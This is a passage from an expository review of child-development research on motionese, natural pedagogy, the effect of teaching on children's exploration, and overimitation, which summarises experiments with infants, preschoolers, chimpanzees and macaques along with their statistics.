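Williamson and Brand (2014) found that 2-year-olds who saw infant-directed demonstrations imitated more of the actions than those who saw adult-directed demonstrations or none. This is better evidence of a benefit than a correlation would be, because the experimenter controlled what each child saw. However, the experimenter changed several things at once, including making larger movements and showing more warmth, so the result does not show which changes helped.

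In *Let's talk action*, Schreiner, van Schaik and colleagues examined parents' natural demonstrations by analysing 35 of the mothers in the earlier recordings of the four cylinders. They combined the measurements of each mother's movements into one score, which explained 12% of the variation in how often infants succeeded. This corresponds to a correlation of 0.35 (95% confidence interval about 0.02 to 0.61). Adding measures of the mother's voice raised the explained variation to 28%, mainly because infants whose mothers used a wider range of pitch succeeded more often. With these measures included, the movement score was only marginally significant.

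High movement scores only partly reflected motionese. Mothers with high scores tended to make longer movements and display the effect for longer, but they also tended to move faster and stay farther from the infant, whereas parents had moved closer for infants than for adults and had slowed down for two of the four objects. So infants did better with mothers who were more infant-directed in some respects and less so in others. The study did not control how the mothers behaved, so capable infants may also have encouraged livelier demonstrations.

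### Informing, holding attention or expressing affection

Parents could produce motionese for at least three reasons. They may be trying to show how an object works, as the model of showing assumes, or to keep the infant watching. They may also just be enjoying themselves with their baby, in which case the movements would express affection and any help with learning would be a side effect.

Enthusiasm, interactiveness and closeness are all consistent with affection. Blurring the demonstrators' faces does not rule out affection as an explanation, because movement also conveys emotion. Schröer, Çetin and colleagues note in *Infants' sensitivity to emotional expressions in actions* that infants are sensitive to emotion in movement by the end of their first year.

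Affection does not as easily explain why parents slowed down for twisting but not for pulling. Schreiner and colleagues found that mothers were similarly selective about when they talked. Mothers talked while demonstrating for 9.6% of the time they held an object if it made a sound, compared with 14.8% if its effect was visible (p = 0.003). Talking over a rattle makes it harder to hear, so we would expect this from someone who wants the infant to notice the sound.

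If affection led mothers to exaggerate both their speech and their movements, mothers who exaggerated their speech more should also have exaggerated their movements more. The correlations between the two were 0.12 and 0.19, and neither was significant. But with 35 mothers, the true correlation could be nearly 0.5, so a shared cause remains possible.

Informing an infant is harder to separate from holding its attention, since an infant has to watch a demonstration to learn from it. Fukuyama and colleagues (2015) tracked mothers who were showing 11- to 13-month-olds how to nest cups. The mothers' movements became more varied after the infant had done something irrelevant with the cups, and less varied after the infant had nested them. The mothers were therefore responding to the infant's progress, which general affection would not explain. If varied movements attract attention, as the theta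 experiment suggests, the mothers may have been trying to regain a distracted infant's attention. They may equally have been trying to correct a mistake.

Adults also adjust their communication when they only believe their partner is a child. In an experiment by Newman-Norlund and colleagues (2009), people communicated a hidden location to a partner they could not see. They made more adjustments for a supposed child than for a supposed adult, even though both partners performed equally well, so the adjustments must have come from assumptions about children. These could be assumptions about what a child understands or about how easily a child gets distracted.

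The four cylinders differed in how people can physically move them as well as in what an infant had to notice. A better test could follow the piano experiments, in which Tominaga and colleagues kept the melody the same and changed only what the student had to learn. Parents could demonstrate a single toy twice, once when the infant needs to learn the movement and once when only the end position matters. We would expect parents to exaggerate different things in the two demonstrations if they want to inform, but not if they only want to hold attention or express affection.

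### Macaque mothers

Similar changes in behaviour occur in long-tailed macaques, which few people would describe as teachers. Macaques at a shrine in Lopburi, Thailand, pull hair from tourists' heads and use it as dental floss. For *Free-Ranging Macaque Mothers Exaggerate Tool-Using Behavior when Observed by Offspring* (Masataka, Koda and colleagues, 2009), researchers scattered hair from hairpieces and filmed seven mothers of one-year-olds. They compared 50 episodes in which no other monkey was near with 50 in which only the infant was within arm's reach and facing its mother.

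When the infant was present, mothers more often took the hair out, looked at it and put it back in. They also snapped their jaws on it more times per insertion, and each bout of flossing lasted longer (p < 0.0001 for all three differences). Masataka and colleagues interpret this as possible evidence that the mothers exaggerate in a way that helps their infants learn.

They consider whether the infants merely distracted the mothers, in which case a mother should need more time or more attempts to clean her teeth. But neither the total duration of an episode nor the number of times she removed the hair (3.4 on average with the infant and 3.8 without) differed significantly.

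These figures could also have a simpler explanation. The mothers made about the same number of cleaning attempts in both situations but grouped them into fewer, longer bouts when the infant was there. A bout ended when the mother pulled the hair out with one hand. A mother who kept hold of it with both hands, for instance to stop the infant from grabbing it, would therefore have longer bouts with more reinsertions. This would not explain the additional jaw snaps, though.

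The study also does not show that infants in particular cause the change. The analysis excluded episodes in which other monkeys came close, so any companion might have had the same effect. The mothers made no facial expressions or gestures towards their infants, and the researchers did not test whether the infants learned anything. All of the roughly 50 monkeys known to floss were adults.

The study therefore does not establish whether exaggeration requires an intention to teach. The macaque mothers gave no other sign of teaching, and they may have changed their behavior for another reason, such as having company. Repetition and pauses near an infant are weak evidence of an intention to teach, in human parents as well as macaques. Responding to a learner's mistakes, as the mothers with the nesting cups did, is stronger evidence, but nobody has reported whether macaque mothers do this.

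### Other cultures

There is very little evidence about motionese outside Europe and North America, and the comparisons of infant- and adult-directed demonstrations described here all come from those two regions. A Japanese team's experiment with nesting cups is an exception, but its main finding is about how mothers responded to their infants' progress.

The existing measures may also suit some cultures better than others. *InCHORRRuS* (Alviar, Jones and Lense, 2025), a review of how caregivers communicate with infants, reports that visual signals are more common in face-to-face interactions in Western cultures, while touch, rocking and bouncing are more common in many other societies. A motion-capture system that records how far a parent's finger travels would not detect teaching by touch.

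## Children shown something on purpose or by accident

Much of what adults show infants about one object, such as a spoon or a button, also applies to others of its kind. In *Natural pedagogy*, Csibra and Gergely (2009) propose that human communication is adapted to pass on this kind of general knowledge, and that infants are prepared to receive it. According to the theory, infants who notice ostensive cues, including eye contact, motherese and their own name, expect the adult to refer to something, and expect what they learn about it to hold for other things of the same kind. If an adult catches an infant's eye and then presses a lamp, the infant should conclude that lamps like this one light up when pressed. An infant who sees the same action by chance might learn only that this lamp lit up this time.

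This readiness would help most where watching does not reveal why an action works. The beginner in the kitchen can't see the bacteria that make hand-washing necessary, so has to trust that the cook is showing something that matters. In *Natural pedagogy as evolutionary adaptation* (2011), Csibra and Gergely argue that this way of learning is probably unique to humans. They know of no other species that learns from others by communicating, although many animals learn from each other and many communicate.

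A pragmatic learner can reach similar conclusions by reasoning about the teacher's choices, so it matters what the teacher knows and whether she had time to finish. According to natural pedagogy, the cues themselves trigger the expectation. In *Two- and 3-year-olds integrate linguistic and pedagogical cues in guiding inductive generalization*, Butler and Tomasello (2016) consider the two views compatible, since children could be born with a bias and later combine it with reasoning about the teacher. Experiments can still distinguish the two views, for instance by giving a child all the cues when the teacher has not finished teaching.

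### A block that picks up paperclips

Butler and Markman (2010), in *Pedagogical Cues Influence Children's Inductive Inference and Exploratory Play*, tested whether children generalise more from a demonstration than from an accident. An experimenter taught 3- and 4-year-olds that a small block was called a "blicket". Later, while tidying up, he either said "Look, watch this!" and used the block to pick up some paperclips, or appeared to drop it on them and said "Oops!" The block was magnetic, so paperclips stuck to it either way. He then put out ten more "blickets", which looked the same but were not magnetic, and left the child to play for a minute.

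A child who expects all blickets to be magnetic should be puzzled when one isn't, and keep trying. Four-year-olds tried to pick up paperclips an average of 9.3 times after the demonstration and 2.9 times after the accident. Among 3-year-olds, 8 of 16 tried after the demonstration and none of 16 after the accident.

"Oops!" may have made the magnetism seem bad, so Butler and Markman repeated the experiment with new children and had the experimenter say "Wow!" in both conditions. The 4-year-olds averaged 7.6 and 2.8 attempts in the two conditions, and the 3-year-olds averaged 5.6 and 1.0. The derived values of d are about 1.3 for the 4-year-olds and 1.0 for the 3-year-olds.

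These experiments do not show that teaching was responsible, because the children who were taught also saw a deliberate action, and the others saw an accident. In a 2012 study, the same researchers added a group who saw the experimenter pick up the paperclips on purpose without addressing the children. Four-year-olds generalised strongly only when the experimenter had addressed them, while three-year-olds did so after any deliberate action.

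Butler and Tomasello found the distinction at younger ages after changing the procedure. Their experimenter did not teach the children a word first. Doing so might have led them to treat everything that followed as a lesson. She walked into the room, complained that somebody had left a mess and started to tidy up. With half the children, she mentioned in passing that "the doffel" was lying there too, and later called the non-magnetic objects "doffels". With the others, she used no name. The table shows the average number of attempts with three non-magnetic objects in 90 seconds, for 16 children per cell.

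| Age and naming | Accident ("Oops!") | On purpose, without addressing the child | On purpose, after "Look!" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years, named | 0.4 | 2.1 | 8.5 |
| 2 years, not named | 0.9 | 2.8 | 4.0 |
| 3 years, named | 3.0 | 4.1 | 9.1 |
| 3 years, not named | 3.4 | 7.3 | 8.4 |

When the object had a name, saying "Look!" made a large difference compared with the same deliberate action without it (d = 1.21 at age 2 and 1.07 at age 3), although with so few children the true values could be anywhere from about 0.3 to 2. When the object had no name, the differences were small and not significant.

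This result is hard to explain if "Look!" simply drew attention to the magnet, because it should then have helped whether or not the object had a name. All but two of the children were watching anyway, and the researchers excluded those two. Among 3-year-olds, naming the object mainly reduced how often they tried after an action that was not addressed to them. Butler and Tomasello suggest that these children reasoned that if magnetism were important to doffels, the experimenter would probably have pointed it out. In a second experiment, the children heard the name only once, before the demonstration, and never for the new objects. Three-year-olds still tried more often after "Look!", but 2-year-olds did not, perhaps because they had needed the name to know which objects belonged together.

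Children do not generalise everything they are shown with ostensive cues. Butler and Tomasello describe earlier work in which an adult made a point of showing preschoolers a superficial property, such as a sticker on the bottom of an object, and the children did not treat it as a defining feature. Children can also generalise without these cues. Butler, Schmidt and colleagues (2015) note in *Young children use pedagogical cues to modulate the strength of normative inferences* that children sometimes take almost any confident action on a new object as the right way to use it. In such cases, teaching may only strengthen a conclusion that children would have reached anyway.

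### Lighting a lamp with the head

In the best-known experiment on this subject, an adult lit a lamp by bending forward and touching it with her forehead (Gergely, Bekkering and Király, *Rational imitation of goal-directed actions in 14-month-olds*). When her hands lay free on the table, 69% of the infants later touched the lamp with their own heads, compared with 21% when she was holding a blanket around her shoulders. The infants seemed to understand that she had no better option when her hands were full, but must have had some reason to use her head when they were free.

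Two of the original researchers later criticized this explanation in *Beyond rational imitation* (Király, Csibra and Gergely, 2013). The paper points out that the explanation counts infants as rational whether or not they copy the head touch, so no result could contradict it. Infants with free hands have no practical reason to use their heads, and all of them used their hands first. The newer explanation is that the adult made her action a lesson by making eye contact and calling the infant's name, so the infants learned that one operates the lamp by touching it with the head.

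To test this, Király and colleagues repeated the experiment with 69 infants and varied whether the adult addressed them. In one version, she looked at the infant, called their name and made eye contact between the three head touches. In the other, the infant was playing on the floor with a parent when the adult came in, rang a buzzer to attract attention and lit the lamp without looking at the infant. A hidden light signalled to her when the infant was watching. All the infants could try the lamp ten minutes later.

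| Infants who used their heads | Adult's hands free | Adult's hands holding the blanket |
|---|---|---|
| Adult addressed the infant | 11 of 17 | 4 of 17 |
| Adult ignored the infant | 5 of 17 | 8 of 18 |

Free hands increased copying when the adult had addressed the infants (p = 0.018) but not when she had ignored them (p = 0.49), and these effects differed significantly (p = 0.012). However, the theory most directly predicts that being addressed makes infants copy the free-handed head touch, which 11 of 17 addressed infants did, compared with 5 of 17 ignored infants. Király and colleagues do not report a test of this difference, but the same kind of test gives a p-value of about 0.08. Apart from the difference in cues, the ignored infants were also about twice as far away and had a parent to play with.

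A second experiment tested other explanations. In the first, the adult had stayed in the room during the test only if she had addressed the infants, so they might have copied her to please her. Király and colleagues showed new infants the communicative, free-handed version and tested them a week later. Nine of 13 used their heads with the adult present, and 9 of 18 did so with only a parent there. The difference was not significant, but these numbers are too small to exclude a social motive. When the adult gave the usual cues but stopped 2 cm short of the lamp, so that it stayed dark, only 1 of 14 infants copied her, so being addressed is evidently not enough if the action has no visible result.

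Ho and colleagues suggest that their distinction between literal and pragmatic interpretation helps explain findings on imitation in infants. But even the literal learner in the formulas should treat a head touch by an adult with free hands as evidence that the lamp had to be touched with the head, because someone who only wanted light would otherwise use her hands. The infants whom the adult ignored did not seem to draw this conclusion. They may not have considered that a lamp could work this way, and communication may bring such odd possibilities to mind.

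### What the replications settled

Other laboratories have repeated the contrast between free and occupied hands with 12- and 14-month-olds, and Király and colleagues list several successful replications. Researchers disagree mostly about the cause. Paulus and colleagues (2011) argue that infants copy what their own bodies can easily do. Infants have to prop themselves up on their hands to touch a lamp with their heads, and they have seen the adult with free hands do this, but not the adult in the blanket. Beisert and colleagues (2012) propose that the adult clutching a blanket distracts infants from what she does with her head.

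Király and colleagues reply that the movements and the blanket were the same whether or not the adult addressed the infant, so neither account predicts that the effect depends on communication. They also note that the infants copied loosely. Of the 28 who used their heads in the first experiment, only three began by touching the lamp with the forehead. Ten used their mouths, and eight only brought their heads within 10 cm of it, which counted as an attempt. This fits a rule such as "use the head" better than automatic copying of a movement. In an earlier study of the head touch, none of the infants who had seen no demonstration used their heads, even though infants put many things in their mouths.

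The looking times do not rule out distraction by the blanket. Infants whom the adult addressed watched her for an average of 36 seconds when she held the blanket and 32 seconds when her hands were free, so the group that copied less looked longer. But the researchers measured only how long infants looked at her, and the infants may have spent the extra time looking at the blanket.

### When teaching stops children exploring

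If children assume that a teacher shows them what matters, they should also learn from what she does not show. Bonawitz, Shafto and colleagues derive this prediction in *The Double-edged Sword of Pedagogy* (2011) from the model used for the rectangle game. A teacher who knows that a toy does four things and wants the child to know it too should demonstrate all four, so if she demonstrates one and stops, the child can infer that there are probably no others.

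A small calculation shows how strong the inference is. Suppose a toy has a tube that squeaks and three other parts, each with an even chance of doing something. A child who discovers the squeak by accident learns nothing about the other parts, so the probability that none of them works remains 1/8. Now suppose that a teacher always shows the tube, never shows parts that do nothing, and uses the showing formula with α = 1 to decide which other working parts to show. Showing a working part doubles the probability a literal learner gives the truth, so she leaves each one out 1/3 of the time. A pragmatic child who sees only the tube should then give each other part a probability of 1/3 ÷ (1/3 + 1) = 1/4 of working. The probability that none of them works rises to (3/4)³, or 42%, and to 73% with α = 3.

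The conclusion depends on the teacher having finished. If she is interrupted after the first demonstration, she might have been about to show more, so the child should keep an open mind.

Bonawitz and colleagues built such a toy from plastic pipes. One tube squeaked when pulled, and the toy had a hidden light, a pad that played notes and a mirror inside a pipe. They tested 85 preschoolers in a museum. In the taught group, the experimenter said "I'm going to show you how my toy works" and pulled the tube twice. A second group got the same lesson, but the experimenter remembered something she had to do and left. In a third, she said she had just found the toy and seemed to make it squeak by accident. A fourth group saw no demonstration. All the children were then told they could play and try to figure out how the toy worked.

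| Average per child | Taught | Teacher interrupted | Accident | No demonstration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time spent playing | 119 s | 180 s | 133 s | 206 s |
| Different kinds of action | 4.0 | 5.3 | 5.9 | 6.2 |
| Share of time on the squeaking tube | 68% | 53% | 38% | – |
| Other functions found, out of 3 | 0.72 | 1.30 | 1.20 | 1.15 |

The taught group differed significantly from the other groups combined on all four measures. The derived effect size (d) is about 0.5 for the functions found and 0.7 for the kinds of action.

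The interrupted lesson is the most informative comparison because those children received the same demonstration and ostensive cues as children whose lesson was not interrupted. Bonawitz and colleagues did not test this comparison separately. Based on the spread implied by their published tests, the p-value would be about 0.05 for functions found and 0.08 for kinds of action. The results point in the predicted direction, but the evidence that children took the interruption into account is weaker than the combined test suggests.

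A second experiment, with 64 children, tested the effect of removing the cues directed at the child. The experimenter taught some children directly. Others watched from two metres away as she taught another child or their own parent, or said to herself that she liked to make her toy squeak. Children who overheard another child's lesson behaved much like those taught directly, and the two groups found an average of 0.75 and 0.50 other functions. The average was 1.31 after a parent's lesson and 1.00 after the experimenter played for her own pleasure. The derived d comparing the two lessons aimed at children with the other two conditions is about 0.6.

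Bonawitz and colleagues explain that a lesson for another child suits anyone who knows as little as that child does, whereas an adult may need to learn something different. Children may also have paid less attention to a familiar parent than to an unfamiliar child, but the researchers consider this less likely because all the groups learned about the squeak equally well.

Bonawitz and colleagues conclude that direct ostensive cues are neither necessary nor sufficient for children to treat a demonstration as teaching. This suggests that preschoolers, at least, reason about the teacher rather than only responding to the cues. They add that their results do not contradict the theory of natural pedagogy, which mainly concerns infants. Older children may have learned that teaching can also happen without eye contact, and the cues directed at the other child may have helped them recognise it.

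Teaching made children explore more in the paperclip experiments and less in the study by Bonawitz and colleagues, but the two measured different kinds of exploration. In the paperclip experiments, the extra exploration consisted of repeating the demonstrated action on new objects. Bonawitz and colleagues counted how many different things children tried on the original toy. Trust in the teacher can explain both results, because a child who trusts the teacher should expect the function to apply to other blickets and should also expect the toy to have no other functions.

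Later studies show that how much teaching limits children's exploration depends on how adults teach. Sebree's undergraduate thesis, *Flexible Minds in Context* (2026), reviews work by Yu and colleagues (2018) in which a knowledgeable teacher asked a question about the toy. The question conveyed the target function while still encouraging children to explore. *Pedagogy Does Not Necessarily Constrain Exploration* (2025) adapted Bonawitz and colleagues' procedure to a new toy with four functions and examined what happens when the adult tells children to explore.

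Sebree tested 220 children aged 3 to 7 with a toy light. The experimenter said either "This is how my toy works" or "I wonder how this toy works", and turned the light on by pressing a button or waving a finger in the air. The surprising wave prompted children to try more kinds of action than the button press did, especially if the experimenter had seemed not to know how the toy worked.

### Judging a teacher who leaves things out

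Gweon, Pelton and colleagues (2014) studied how children judge a teacher when they know what she has left out. The children in the museum had no way of knowing that their teacher had withheld three functions, but in this study 6- and 7-year-olds explored a toy before watching a teacher demonstrate one function to someone else. They rated the teacher lower if the toy had other functions than if it had only that one, although the demonstration was identical. Butler and Tomasello describe the children as using both what the teacher demonstrated and what she deliberately omitted to judge whether she was informative and helpful.

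Children also explored a new toy more broadly when the teacher demonstrating one of its functions had previously left things out. The model would predict this for a learner who stops interpreting demonstrations pragmatically. The result means that a demonstration limits exploration less once a child has reason to doubt the teacher.

### Communication or mere attention?

Eye contact and a lilting voice interest infants, so they could improve learning without conveying any intention to teach. Much of the argument is about gaze following, in which an infant looks where an adult is looking. Senju and Csibra (2008) found that 6-month-olds followed an adult's gaze if she had first looked at them or spoken to them in infant-directed speech, but not if an animation had drawn their attention to her.

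Szufnarowska and colleagues (2014) suspected that the animation was too weak a substitute. In some of their videos, the adult looked down and shivered before turning to an object, without looking at the infant. Six-month-olds followed her gaze after the shiver, as they did after eye contact, but not when she had only looked down. Gredebäck and colleagues (2018) also found gaze following with and without ostensive cues, in 94 infants. These results contradict the strong claim that infants follow gaze only when an adult addresses them. Neither study tested whether infants generalise more from what they see after being addressed.

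Hernik and Broesch (2019) found that infants of 5 to 7 months in a small-scale society in Vanuatu followed gaze after infant-directed speech but not after adult-directed speech. This supports the theory and extends the evidence beyond Western families, but it does not settle the dispute, because infant-directed speech also attracts more attention. In the largest relevant study, the ManyBabies Consortium (2020) tested 2,329 infants in 67 laboratories and found that they listened longer to infant-directed speech (d of about 0.35). No collaboration of that size seems to have tested whether ostensive cues make infants expect general knowledge.

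One of the main results on that question has not been replicated. Yoon, Johnson and Csibra (2008) reported that 9-month-olds remembered what an object looked like if an adult had pointed it out to them, and where it was if she had merely reached for it. This fitted the theory, because appearance is usually a lasting feature of a kind of object and location is not. Silverstein and colleagues (2019) tried to replicate the result twice, the second time after consulting one of the original researchers, and failed both times. The cues did change what the infants attended to, since they looked more at the adult's face when she was communicating and more at her hand when she was not. *Two-year-old children preferentially transmit simple actions but not pedagogically demonstrated actions* reports a contrary result from older children. When two-year-olds passed on what they knew, they did not favour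 the actions an adult had taught them.

The psychologist Cecilia Heyes explains children's readiness to learn from teachers differently. In her view, infants inherit only a general interest in people and a general ability to learn by association. They gradually learn to treat eye contact and similar signals as signs that a lesson is coming, because looking at an adult who is addressing them often leads to something rewarding or useful. If she is right, receptiveness to teaching is itself a product of culture. Evidence that the whole set of responses to these signals appears very early in humans, or that other animals lack parts of it, would instead favour an inherited adaptation.

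Critics have questioned why infants should expect communication to be about kinds of things. In *György Gergely on genericity*, Gergely replies that the bias lets infants learn shared, general knowledge from communication as well as information about the particular situation, and that evolution favoured it for this reason. The experiments with preschoolers can't distinguish between his view and Heyes's, because 3-year-olds have already had three years of being taught. But they make it unlikely that attention alone explains the results at that age, since the effect of "Look!" depended on whether the object had a name, and the effect of overhearing a lesson depended on whom it was for.

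## Children copying actions that do nothing

The preschoolers with the squeaking toy drew conclusions from what their teacher left out, and children also respond to unnecessary actions that a demonstrator adds. If an adult taps a box before opening it, many children tap it too, even when they can see that tapping does nothing, which psychologists call overimitation. This may be a sensible way to learn from someone who seems to know more, even though it can look thoughtless.

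### The transparent box

In *Causal knowledge and imitation/emulation switching in chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) and children*, Horner and Whiten (2005) compared 12 chimpanzees aged 2 to 6 at a Ugandan sanctuary with 16 children aged 3 and 4 at Scottish nurseries. A woman removed a bolt from the top of a box and poked a stick into the hole beneath, where it only hit a barrier. She then opened a door at the front and used the stick to pull out a reward. One version of the box was opaque and the other was transparent, so that anyone could see that the stick in the top hole never came near the reward.

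Everyone watched three demonstrations before their first attempt and tried both boxes. The table shows the median share of stick insertions that went into the useless top hole.

| Group | Opaque box | Transparent box |
|---|---|---|
| Chimpanzees, opaque box first | 59% | 6% |
| Chimpanzees, transparent box first | 8% | 0% |
| Children, opaque box first | 71% | 80% |
| Children, transparent box first | 80% | 75% |

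The chimpanzees largely stopped using the top hole once they could see the barrier, and those who began with the transparent box mostly ignored the top of the opaque one too. The children used the top hole whether or not they could see inside.

In a pilot study, children told the experimenter that the game was about copying, and they were eager to show her how well they could do it. So in the main experiment, she told the children that they could do whatever they thought necessary and that she would not see them, and then left the room. This makes it less likely that they copied to impress her, but three identical demonstrations may still have suggested that copying was the point. The comparison between species is also weakened because the demonstrator was human, so only the children were watching a member of their own species.

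### Warning children about silly steps

Lyons, Young and Keil (2007), in *The hidden structure of overimitation*, tried to stop children from overimitating by training 63 of them, aged 3 to 5, to spot useless actions. For instance, the experimenter tapped a jar with a feather before unscrewing the lid, and praised children who said the feather was unnecessary. He then took a toy turtle out of an unfamiliar, largely transparent object, again including a useless step, and left the room so the child could get the turtle out alone.

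For three such objects, children who saw the demonstration had 147, 22 and 5 times the odds of performing the useless step, compared with children who had the same training but never saw the demonstration. For the first object, the reported statistics imply that about 95% of the children who saw the demonstration and about 11% of the others performed the step. Children who had done best in the training copied as often as the rest.

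Afterwards, the experimenter announced that the study was over and handed out a prize. He then pretended to be in a hurry and asked the child to check whether his assistant had put the turtles back. Copying did not fall significantly for two of the objects. For the first object, it fell to about half of the children, which was still about four times the rate among children who had seen no demonstration. However, *'Over-imitation'* (Hoehl, Keupp and colleagues, 2019), a review of 54 studies, describes a later experiment by McGuigan and Robertson in which children of similar age switched to the efficient method once the experiment was officially over.

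Lyons and colleagues also warned 29 new children that the experimenter might do something "silly and extra", and told them to do only what they had to. These children did not copy significantly less than the unwarned ones. But each child tried only one of two objects, and the difference for one object had a p-value of about 0.10. The warning could therefore have had a moderate effect that the experiment was too small to confirm.

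### A demonstrator who knows the toy

With a puzzle box, nobody can say exactly how strongly a child should believe that a strange step matters. Buchsbaum, Gopnik and colleagues (2011), in *Children's imitation of causal action sequences*, used toys with hidden workings and controlled what the evidence implied about which actions mattered. An experimenter performed three actions in a row, such as knocking, stretching and rolling, and then the toy either played music or stayed silent. She secretly triggered the music by remote control.

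In the first experiment, the experimenter told 81 children, with an average age of four and a half, that she did not know how to make the toy play. She then tried five sequences of actions, each twice. If the actions are labelled A to E, one group saw ABC work every time it appeared and two other sequences fail. A second group saw ABC, DBC and EBC work but ADC and AEC fail, which suggests that BC might be enough to make the toy play. A third group saw all five of these sequences work, which suggests that C alone might be enough.

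In the second experiment, an experimenter showed the BC evidence to 27 new children. She told them "I'm going to show you how it works" and acted as though she expected each result. The table shows what the children did on their turn.

| Evidence and demonstrator | A successful three-action sequence | BC alone | C alone | Something else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABC works, demonstrator does not know | 20 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
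| Sequences ending in BC work, demonstrator does not know | 10 | 7 | 0 | 10 |
| All sequences work, demonstrator does not know | 8 | 0 | 8 | 11 |
| Sequences ending in BC work, demonstrator is teaching | 14 | 0 | 0 | 13 |

The children had never seen BC demonstrated on its own. When the demonstrator knew as little as they did, seven of them still worked out that it might be sufficient, but none tried it when she was teaching. The relative frequency of three-action sequences and BC differed significantly between the two conditions (p < 0.01).

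The main change was that the shortcut disappeared. The number of children who copied a full sequence rose only from 10 to 14 out of 27, which would not be significant by itself (p of about 0.4). About half of the taught children did something else, such as inventing new combinations. Teaching was also not the only difference between the demonstrators. The one who taught knew the toy, while the other did not and suggested that "we could try some things", which invites experimentation. The comparison also spans two experiments, so the children were not randomly assigned to a demonstrator.

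### Why copying can be reasonable

Buchsbaum and colleagues explain these choices with a Bayesian model. The learner treats each sequence they have seen, and each shorter ending of it, as a possible cause of the music, then uses the evidence to rule some out. If ADC doesn't produce music, for example, C alone can't be enough. The settings that best fitted the first experiment gave each three-action sequence roughly a 31% chance of being a cause before any evidence, each two-action sequence 10%, and each single action less than 3%. So even when the adult didn't know what caused the music, the children seemed to expect that most of her actions had a purpose.

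A demonstrator's knowledge and goals affect how strongly her actions count as evidence. Suppose a child sees the actions ABC followed by music, and at first considers it equally likely that the toy needs all three actions or only BC. If the demonstrator picks actions at random, she is just as likely to try ABC in either case, so the child should still assign a probability of 1/2 to all three being necessary.

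Now suppose she knows how the toy works and performs only sequences that work. ABC is like the pavement in the earlier example, because it works whether or not all three actions are necessary, and BC is like the grass. After seeing ABC once, the child should believe that all three actions are necessary with probability 2/3 if she only wants music and has no preference between working sequences, and 4/5 if she is teaching with α = 1. After three such demonstrations, each chosen independently, these probabilities rise to 89% and 98%.

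The full model, with its settings unchanged from the first experiment, made predictions that correlated at 0.99 with the children's choices in the second. That is impressive for a prediction, although the correlation was calculated from only a few proportions.

Overimitation is less puzzling for two further reasons. First, a demonstrator's actions can be informative even when she isn't teaching. Someone who wants music and dislikes effort would skip a useless action, so her doing it suggests that it has an effect. Second, a child can copy an action without being convinced that it matters. If an extra action loses the child 1 point and failing to get the reward loses 10, the action is worth including whenever the chance that it is necessary exceeds 10%.

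### Do children believe that the useless step works?

Lyons and colleagues argue that children automatically treat an adult's purposeful actions on a new object as causes, and so form false beliefs about how the object works. Their best evidence comes from an object in two halves. The experimenter performed a useless action on one half and took a toy turtle out of the other. The odds that children would copy the useless action were about five times as high when a connector joined the halves as when the halves stood apart (p = 0.04). With the halves apart, children performed the action no more often than children who had seen no demonstration. Children who copied only to please the adult or join in a game should have copied it in both cases.

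Other results are hard to explain by false belief. Hoehl and colleagues describe an experiment by Nielsen, Kapitány and Elkins in which the adult performed the useless actions after reaching the goal, when they could no longer contribute to it. Children still copied them at high rates. *The Social Modulation of Imitation Fidelity in School-Age Children* (Marsh, Ropar and Hamilton, 2014) tested 94 children aged 5 to 8 with simple, familiar objects. Those who had copied a useless action were more likely to call it silly afterwards.

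Kenward, Karlsson and Persson (2011) asked 5-year-olds to explain what they were about to do. The children could say what the necessary action was for, but many who planned to perform the useless one did not know why. This looks more like uncertainty than a firm false belief, though children may know things they cannot put into words.

### Do they think it is the proper way?

Children may think the useless step is part of how one ought to do the task. Keupp, Behne and Rakoczy (2018) point out that such a norm would apply to everyone, not just to the child and the demonstrator. Keupp's earlier experiments support this explanation. Children protested when a puppet left out the useless step, and some called this incorrect. They protested more when the adult had presented the actions as a conventional activity than when she had presented them as a way to get a result. It is hard to explain why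 a child would correct a puppet that still reached the goal if the child only had a false belief about the mechanism or wanted the adult to like them.

The result with the object in two halves counts against this explanation, because a norm could just as well require an action on a separate object. Hoehl and colleagues suggest that social pressure explains why other studies found something different. Children did copy actions on things unconnected to the reward when the experimenter stayed in the room or used the language of rules. Lyons and colleagues had left the children alone and taught them beforehand that some of the experimenter's actions were silly.

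### Do they want to be like the demonstrator?

Nielsen and Blank (2011) had children watch two adults open the same container, only one of whom included useless actions. One adult then left, and the other handed over the container. Children copied the useless actions if the adult who had performed them stayed, and left them out if she had gone. They had seen that these actions were unnecessary, so they most likely copied them because they wanted to match the person in front of them.

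If affiliation were the main cause, children should copy more from people they like. *Evidence for a dual-process account of over-imitation* reports that children copied kind and unkind demonstrators equally at first, and favoured the kind one only after learning there was more than one way to do the task. In *Carry-over effects of tool functionality and previous unsuccessfulness increase overimitation in children*, a study of 131 French and German 9- and 10-year-olds, the emotion the demonstrator displayed made no difference. Children copied more if they had previously failed at the task, which suggests that they were relying on someone who seemed to know more than they did.

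Autistic children provide another test, since many of them are less interested in social contact. Some studies found that they overimitate less than other children, while others found no difference.

### Do they trust a teacher not to waste steps?

Buchsbaum and colleagues' second experiment supports this explanation but does not separate teaching from knowledge. A later experiment with 3- to 5-year-olds, described by Tecwyn, Seed and Buchsbaum (2020) in *Sensitivity to Ostension is Not Sufficient for Pedagogical Reasoning by Toddlers*, did separate them. The demonstrator performed two actions and received a reward. When she addressed the children, they copied both actions even if the first was physically implausible as a cause, for example because it was done on a separate box. They copied the implausible action less when she acted on purpose but did not address them. In Lyons and colleagues'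 experiment, a gap between the two halves was enough to stop the copying, perhaps because the training had given children a reason to doubt that demonstrator.

Tecwyn and colleagues then gave the same task to 42 toddlers aged 18 to 30 months. The toddlers copied the first action more when it was on the same box as the reward. It made no difference whether the demonstrator addressed them, ignored them or did not seem to notice what she was doing. Ostensive cues alone were not enough to increase copying at this age, and the reasoning about teachers may develop later.

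Several studies found that preschoolers and older children also overimitate when nobody is teaching them. Hoehl, Zettersten and colleagues (2014) showed 5-year-olds either an adult who had played with them and spoke to them, or a stranger who never looked at them. The children copied both about equally often, even though they were alone when they tried the box. In Marsh and colleagues' experiment, the older children copied more when the demonstrator did not make eye contact. Wood, Kendal and Flynn (2012) found that 5-year-olds copied an adult more than a child, but whether the demonstrator claimed to know the task made little difference.

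These results count against the claim that overimitation depends on being taught. They count less against the broader idea that children assume people act sensibly, because a stranger who wants a reward also has no reason to waste effort. Being addressed did matter when children had two methods to choose from. After learning the long method from the friendly adult, the 5-year-olds in the 2014 study saw a second adult use the short one. They switched if she addressed them, but tended to keep the useless steps if she did not.

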